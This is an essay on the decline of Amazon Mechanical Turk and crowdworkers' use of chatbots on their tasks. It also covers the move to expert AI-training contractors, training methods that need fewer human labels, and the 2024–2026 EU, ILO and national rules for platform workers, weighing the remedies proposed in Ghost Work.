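By 2023, some MTurk workers were handing tasks to AI. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid 44 workers to shorten summaries of medical research. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognize machine-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model.

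News reports about the closure often repeated the higher figure without its context. TechRadar described it as the share of "surveyed workers" who relied on AI, though the workers hadn't been asked whether they used it, and The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* applied it to MTurk's workers in general. The estimate came from a small group doing a writing task that is unusually easy to paste into a chatbot, so it can't show how many people used AI to answer surveys or label photographs.

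Even so, it was bad for the marketplace. MTurk's rules barred workers from using automated methods in place of their own judgment, because requesters were paying for human judgment. Requesters could get a chatbot's answers more cheaply by using the chatbot directly.

The chatbot's answer might also be better. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli compared ChatGPT with MTurk workers at sorting tweets and news articles by topic, stance and similar features. They found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. They still needed people to decide which answers were correct, but used trained annotators rather than an anonymous crowd.

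### Paying experts instead

While MTurk declined, other companies grew by hiring people to train newer models. Scale AI and Surge AI supply AI developers with labeled data and evaluations, Prolific recruits people for research studies and AI training, and Mercor finds professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. A worker might now write a difficult legal question and list the points a good answer should cover, instead of labeling a couch. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024.

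Mercor said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors, that they earned over $85 an hour on average, and that it paid them more than $1.5 million a day in total. At $85 an hour, $1.5 million pays for about 17,600 hours of work, which is roughly 35 minutes a day for each contractor, or eight-hour days for about 2,200 people. Many contractors presumably did no work on a given day, as on MTurk, where most account holders did few tasks.

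Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work people do. One hour at $85 costs as much as 48 hours at the median wage that Hara and colleagues found on MTurk. An AI company could therefore spend much more on human data while paying for far fewer hours.

Some generalists have already lost their jobs because of the shift to experts. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had laid off about 500 people, around a third of the team that trained its chatbot, Grok. Most were generalist tutors, and xAI said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 contractors that July, but this is weaker evidence about automation, because several large customers had reduced their business with Scale after Meta bought nearly half of the company.

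### Training with fewer human labels

Developers have also found ways to train models without asking a person about each answer. They had usually shown people two answers, asked which was better, and trained the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic instead had a model choose the less harmful answer, following a short list of written principles. They still used human choices to train the model to be helpful.

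Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google tested the substitution more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one summarization model on people's preferences and another on an AI's. Human judges preferred the first to an earlier model 73 percent of the time, and the second 71 percent of the time. When the judges compared the two directly, they split evenly. For this task, at least, the judges detected no advantage in using human labels over AI labels.

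A different method works when a computer can check the answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics and programming problems, rewarding it when its final answer was correct or its code passed tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent without any human examples of how to reason. The company did use some human editing to make the finished version, R1, more readable.

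People still have to write the principles, set the problems and check whether the tests reward the right thing, and experts do much of this work. But while MTurk workers were paid to label one picture at a time, a single set of tests can grade millions of answers, so the hours of human work need not grow with the amount of training.

Automation's last mile may have moved to more skilled people. The growth of Mercor and Surge AI supports this reading, as does xAI's decision to replace generalists with specialists. The last mile may instead be shrinking, with experts at an earlier stage of the process that MTurk's workers have already been through. The evidence that it is shrinking is stronger for the simple labeling and checking that Gray and Suri mostly studied. It is too early to tell for expert work, because companies publish headcounts and revenue but rarely the total hours they pay for.

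If the work has moved, most MTurk workers cannot easily follow it. Many had degrees, so some might qualify for the new work, but a company looking for cardiologists is unlikely to hire someone who spent ten years learning to judge flagged photographs quickly.

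## What did the authors propose, and what has been done?

American employment law divides workers into employees and independent contractors, and online platforms almost always treat their workers as contractors. Most employees have a right to the minimum wage, overtime pay and unemployment insurance. Contractors generally have none of these, on the assumption that a self-employed plumber or accountant can set prices and turn down bad customers. Joan could choose her hours on MTurk, but requesters set the prices and Amazon could close her account.

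The book's main legal precedent comes from Microsoft. Gray and Suri describe how, in the late 1980s, the company gave temporary workers nearly the same tasks as its permanent staff. These "permatemps" worked full-time hours for years under the same managers. The Internal Revenue Service audited Microsoft in 1989 and decided that about 600 of its contractors were really employees, because the company completely controlled their work. In 1992 a group of temps sued for the same benefits as permanent staff. The case, *Vizcaino v. Microsoft*, ended in 2000, when roughly 8,000 people shared a $97 million settlement, or about $12,000 each before legal fees.

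Gray and Suri regard the case as a missed opportunity because the settlement left open what kind of worker a permatemp was. Appeals judges had ruled that Microsoft wrongly kept some of the workers out of an employee stock plan, but the case produced no general rule for long-term temps. Even a clear ruling might not have helped Joan much. A permatemp worked for one company, while an MTurk worker like Joan could do tasks for 30 requesters in a day. Amazon controlled her account but usually wasn't the company giving her the work.

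### What the book asks for

Some of Gray and Suri's proposals are changes that platforms could make themselves, and others would need new laws. Their reader's guide gives many of them, and Matt Bodie, a law professor who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2019, adds several more:

- Platforms should help workers talk to each other and work together.
- Workers should control their credentials and reputations and be able to take them to another platform. Someone with 50,000 approved tasks on MTurk had to start from nothing elsewhere.
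- Governments should penalize companies that misclassify workers, pay them late or don't pay them.
- Health care and other benefits should not depend on a full-time job with one employer. The money could come from public programs or a universal basic income.
- Unions, or bodies like them, should match workers with jobs and settle disputes, especially about pay.
- Platforms and their customers should follow a shared "good work code".
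- Companies should stop presenting human work to consumers as seamless AI.

Gray and Suri also want a new legal definition of employment that does not center on full-time work. Bodie complains in his review that they say little else about it. He suggests they could have started from the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal minimum-wage law, which defines "employ" to include to "suffer or permit" someone to work. Read broadly, those words could apply to a company that knowingly accepts someone's work without giving any orders.

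The missing definition is a serious gap, because a government can't fairly penalize misclassification until it has defined the right classification. The proposals on reputation, benefits and unpaid work are stronger because they could help workers however the law classifies them.

### Two better platforms

Ghost Work cites LeadGenius and Amara as evidence that a platform can treat workers well and stay in business. LeadGenius set a minimum wage and put new workers on a 90-day trial. Those who passed had to log in for at least 20 hours a week, and those who were consistently on time for their shifts got an automatic 8 percent raise. The company also had a mentoring system, and some workers moved up to full-time jobs at its headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area.

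These rules made income more predictable but took away some of the freedom that attracted people to on-demand work. A parent who fits tasks around a baby's naps, for example, can't commit to a shift.

Amara let people choose between volunteering and paid work. Its on-demand team grew from about 200 members to more than 3,000, but Amara paid an average of only 350 of them a month, or about 12 percent. In 2015 it covered its costs from earned revenue for the first time. Gray and Suri hope that platforms like Amara will eventually let workers negotiate their wages and share in profits.

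The two cases show that better terms were possible for some kinds of work, but not that a marketplace selling huge batches of one-cent tasks could have offered the same terms and kept its customers. LeadGenius and Amara sold sales research and captions, which clients may value enough to pay extra for quality. One break-even year is also weak evidence that a business can last. Since the book came out in 2019, software has become good at captioning, translating and finding company information, so both business models now face much cheaper competition.

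### Would the remedies cost people work?

Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, thinks the proposals would hurt the people they are meant to help. In Mind Matters' *Book Review*, he argues that employers owe employees protections because employers control the workplace and the hours. Online workers choose both, so he sees no moral reason for a company to take on the same responsibility. He also sees an inconsistency in the book's complaints that workers face too much competition for tasks and that joining the platforms is too hard, because making it easier to join would increase competition.

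Bartlett is right about competition. If MTurk had doubled its pay and let anyone join, more people would have competed for the same tasks. LeadGenius avoided this partly by limiting who could stay, which helped the workers it kept.

His argument about control is weaker. A requester can control someone's work without an office by setting a timer, rejecting the answer and damaging the worker's record. Silberman, Irani and Ross (2010), in *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork*, noted that requesters could see how often a worker's answers had failed, while workers couldn't see how often a requester rejected work. They accepted that two people who make a deal both expect to gain from it, but added that this "tells us nothing about the conditions of the transaction".

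Kauffman, the former full-time MTurk worker, makes a similar point from experience. She joined in 2015 after an illness forced her to work from home, when remote jobs were much rarer, and writes that she had "no meaningful choice" about the pay. Her lack of alternatives explains why someone might accept a bad deal, but it doesn't show that a reform would help, because people with no alternative lose the most if higher costs drive requesters away. Silberman, Irani and Ross said explicitly that they did not think workers would be better off without MTurk.

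Whether higher pay eliminates work depends on what the requester would do instead. Suppose a label is worth 10 cents to a company that pays 4 cents for it. A minimum price of 6 cents raises the worker's pay, and the company still gains by buying the label. Suri's research on market power suggests that many MTurk requesters could have paid more in 2019 and still gained. But if a model can supply an equally good label for a tenth of a cent, the company will stop hiring people at 6 cents, and probably at 4 cents too. For simple tasks, Bartlett's warning is more convincing now than when he made it, although low pay wouldn't keep people employed on most of those tasks either.

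Bartlett does agree with Gray and Suri about appeals. He thinks companies everywhere need a person with the authority to correct an automated decision, and he suggests this may determine whether technology brings freedom or oppression.

### Who controls the work?

Critics on the left worry instead that friendlier platforms would leave the same people in charge. In *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, Qin and Cheon (2026) draw on labor process theory, a tradition going back to Karl Marx that studies how employers get as much work as possible from the hours they pay for. They argue that designers of workplace technology have mostly studied how workers coordinate with each other and neglected the relationship between workers and owners.

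This criticism applies to several of Gray and Suri's proposals. A chat tool may help Poonam and Sanjay finish more tasks, but it gives them no say over the price. LeadGenius's teams and mentors fit fairly well what the theory calls "responsible autonomy", which means giving workers some freedom so that they use their initiative for the company's benefit. Gray and Suri even recommend collaboration partly because it can improve the quality of the work and please customers.

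Their proposals for unions and for penalties over unpaid work are less vulnerable, because they would give workers some power against a platform. The theory is also hard to use for ranking reforms. In Qin and Cheon's account of Marx, workers are exploited when they produce more value than they receive in wages, however good the pay. That applies to a software engineer as well as to Joan, so it doesn't help much in deciding what Joan needs first.

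Telling consumers about the work would change even less. An Uber passenger who learned about Ayesha would still have no influence over her timer. Kumuda and Lakshya valued being anonymous to requesters, so disclosure would have to reveal that a person did the work without identifying the worker.

Turkopticon instead gave workers information about requesters, which was more useful. It began in 2008 as a browser add-on that showed other workers' reviews beside each task. Workers rated requesters on communication, generosity, fairness and promptness, so others could avoid bad requesters before doing any work. By 2010 it had more than 7,000 reviews of over 3,000 requesters, only about two each, and few workers used the add-on. Some workers also told its makers that an outside database was no substitute for a reputation system built into MTurk.

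Turkopticon later became a worker-run advocacy group. Kauffman, who became an organizer there in 2020, writes that its members met MTurk staff to discuss mass rejections, faulty suspensions and a security check that could ban family members for sharing an internet connection. Workers had also organized a letter-writing campaign to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, asking for better conditions. Amazon was free to ignore the workers because the National Labor Relations Act, which requires companies to bargain with their employees' unions, excludes independent contractors.

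### New laws, mostly not yet working

Since 2024, governments have adopted two major sets of rules that cover online task workers as well as drivers and couriers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to platforms that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them, wherever the platforms are based, but it covers only people working inside the EU. It would cover someone labeling pictures in Lisbon, but not Ayesha in Hyderabad, even if she were checking a driver in Paris.

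Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law, but 23 of the 27 missed the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having passed the necessary laws. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) groups with those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. A directive generally creates duties for private companies only through national law, so most European workers can't yet use these rights against a platform.

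The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* on June 12, 2026. The treaty covers online workers whether they are employees or self-employed, although a country may exclude limited categories of them. It takes effect 12 months after two countries ratify it, so it can't bind any country before June 2027. The vote was 406 to 8, with the United States voting against, according to *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, a summary by the employment law firm Littler.

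**Pay and appeals.** The directive comes closest to the book's proposals on algorithmic cruelty. Under it, a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. If an automated system helped decide not to pay someone, the platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. These rights extend to most self-employed workers, but they may not help when a requester rejects work by hand, as many did on MTurk, because the duty falls on the platform and concerns automated decisions.

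The ILO treaty requires platforms to pay workers what they are due, in full and on time. But what a contractor is due depends largely on the contract, and under MTurk's terms, requesters paid only if they were satisfied. The treaty guarantees the minimum wage only to employees and asks governments to consider it for everyone else.

New York State's Freelance Isn't Free Act, which took effect in 2024, penalizes clients who pay late. It covers contracts worth at least $800, counting all work for the same client over 120 days. Someone earning Joan's $40 a day would have to work 20 full days for a single requester within that period to qualify.

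**Reputation and contact.** European workers will be able to take their ratings and reviews with them for free, and to have one platform send them directly to another. The new platform doesn't have to give them any weight, and a 98 percent approval rate on one site may mean little on the next. Platforms must also provide private, unmonitored channels where workers can talk to each other and to their representatives, whereas Turkopticon's organizers had to build their own.

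**Employment status.** The directive requires courts to presume that a person is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. This will probably help couriers and drivers most, because an app that sets the route, price and deadline leaves plenty of evidence of control. Control is harder to show for an online worker who picks tasks from many requesters. The best-known victories so far also involve delivery and driving. Simet and Bacciarelli mention the Spanish Supreme Court's 2020 ruling that Glovo's couriers were employees, and a Dutch fine of €825 million against Uber in August 2026 for dismissing drivers automatically.

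American workers have had much less certainty. The Labor Department issued a rule in 2021 on who counts as a contractor and another in 2024, then stopped applying the 2024 rule in its investigations in 2025. Kauffman wrote in September 2026 that the United States still had no comprehensive federal framework to protect data workers.

**Benefits.** India has gone furthest toward benefits that don't depend on being an employee. Its Code on Social Security, which came into force in November 2025, recognizes platform workers as a separate group and provides for contributions from platforms. Business Today's *Centre constitutes National Social Security Boards for gig, platform workers* (2026) reports that the government didn't set up a national board to advise on the schemes until October 2026. Business Standard's *Gig workers' social security* (2026) describes how hard it is to track people across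 several apps and work out who qualifies. The code's definition of platform work is broad enough to include online tasks, but contributions will be harder to collect from a foreign website than from a delivery company with offices in Delhi.

Elsewhere the gap remains. The European presumption of employment does not apply to social security cases unless a country chooses to extend it. The ILO treaty promises platform workers the same access to social security as others with the same employment status, which does little for contractors in countries that give contractors no social security. A 2023 Utah law lets companies contribute to portable benefits without the contributions counting as evidence that they are employers, but it doesn't require them to contribute.

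**Disclosure.** Neither the directive nor the treaty requires a company to tell its customers that people did the work. The directive does require platforms to tell national authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through them, broken down by how active they are. On request, platforms must also give the average hours and income of regular workers. If authorities publish these figures, researchers will no longer have to estimate the size of this workforce in the EU from surveys.
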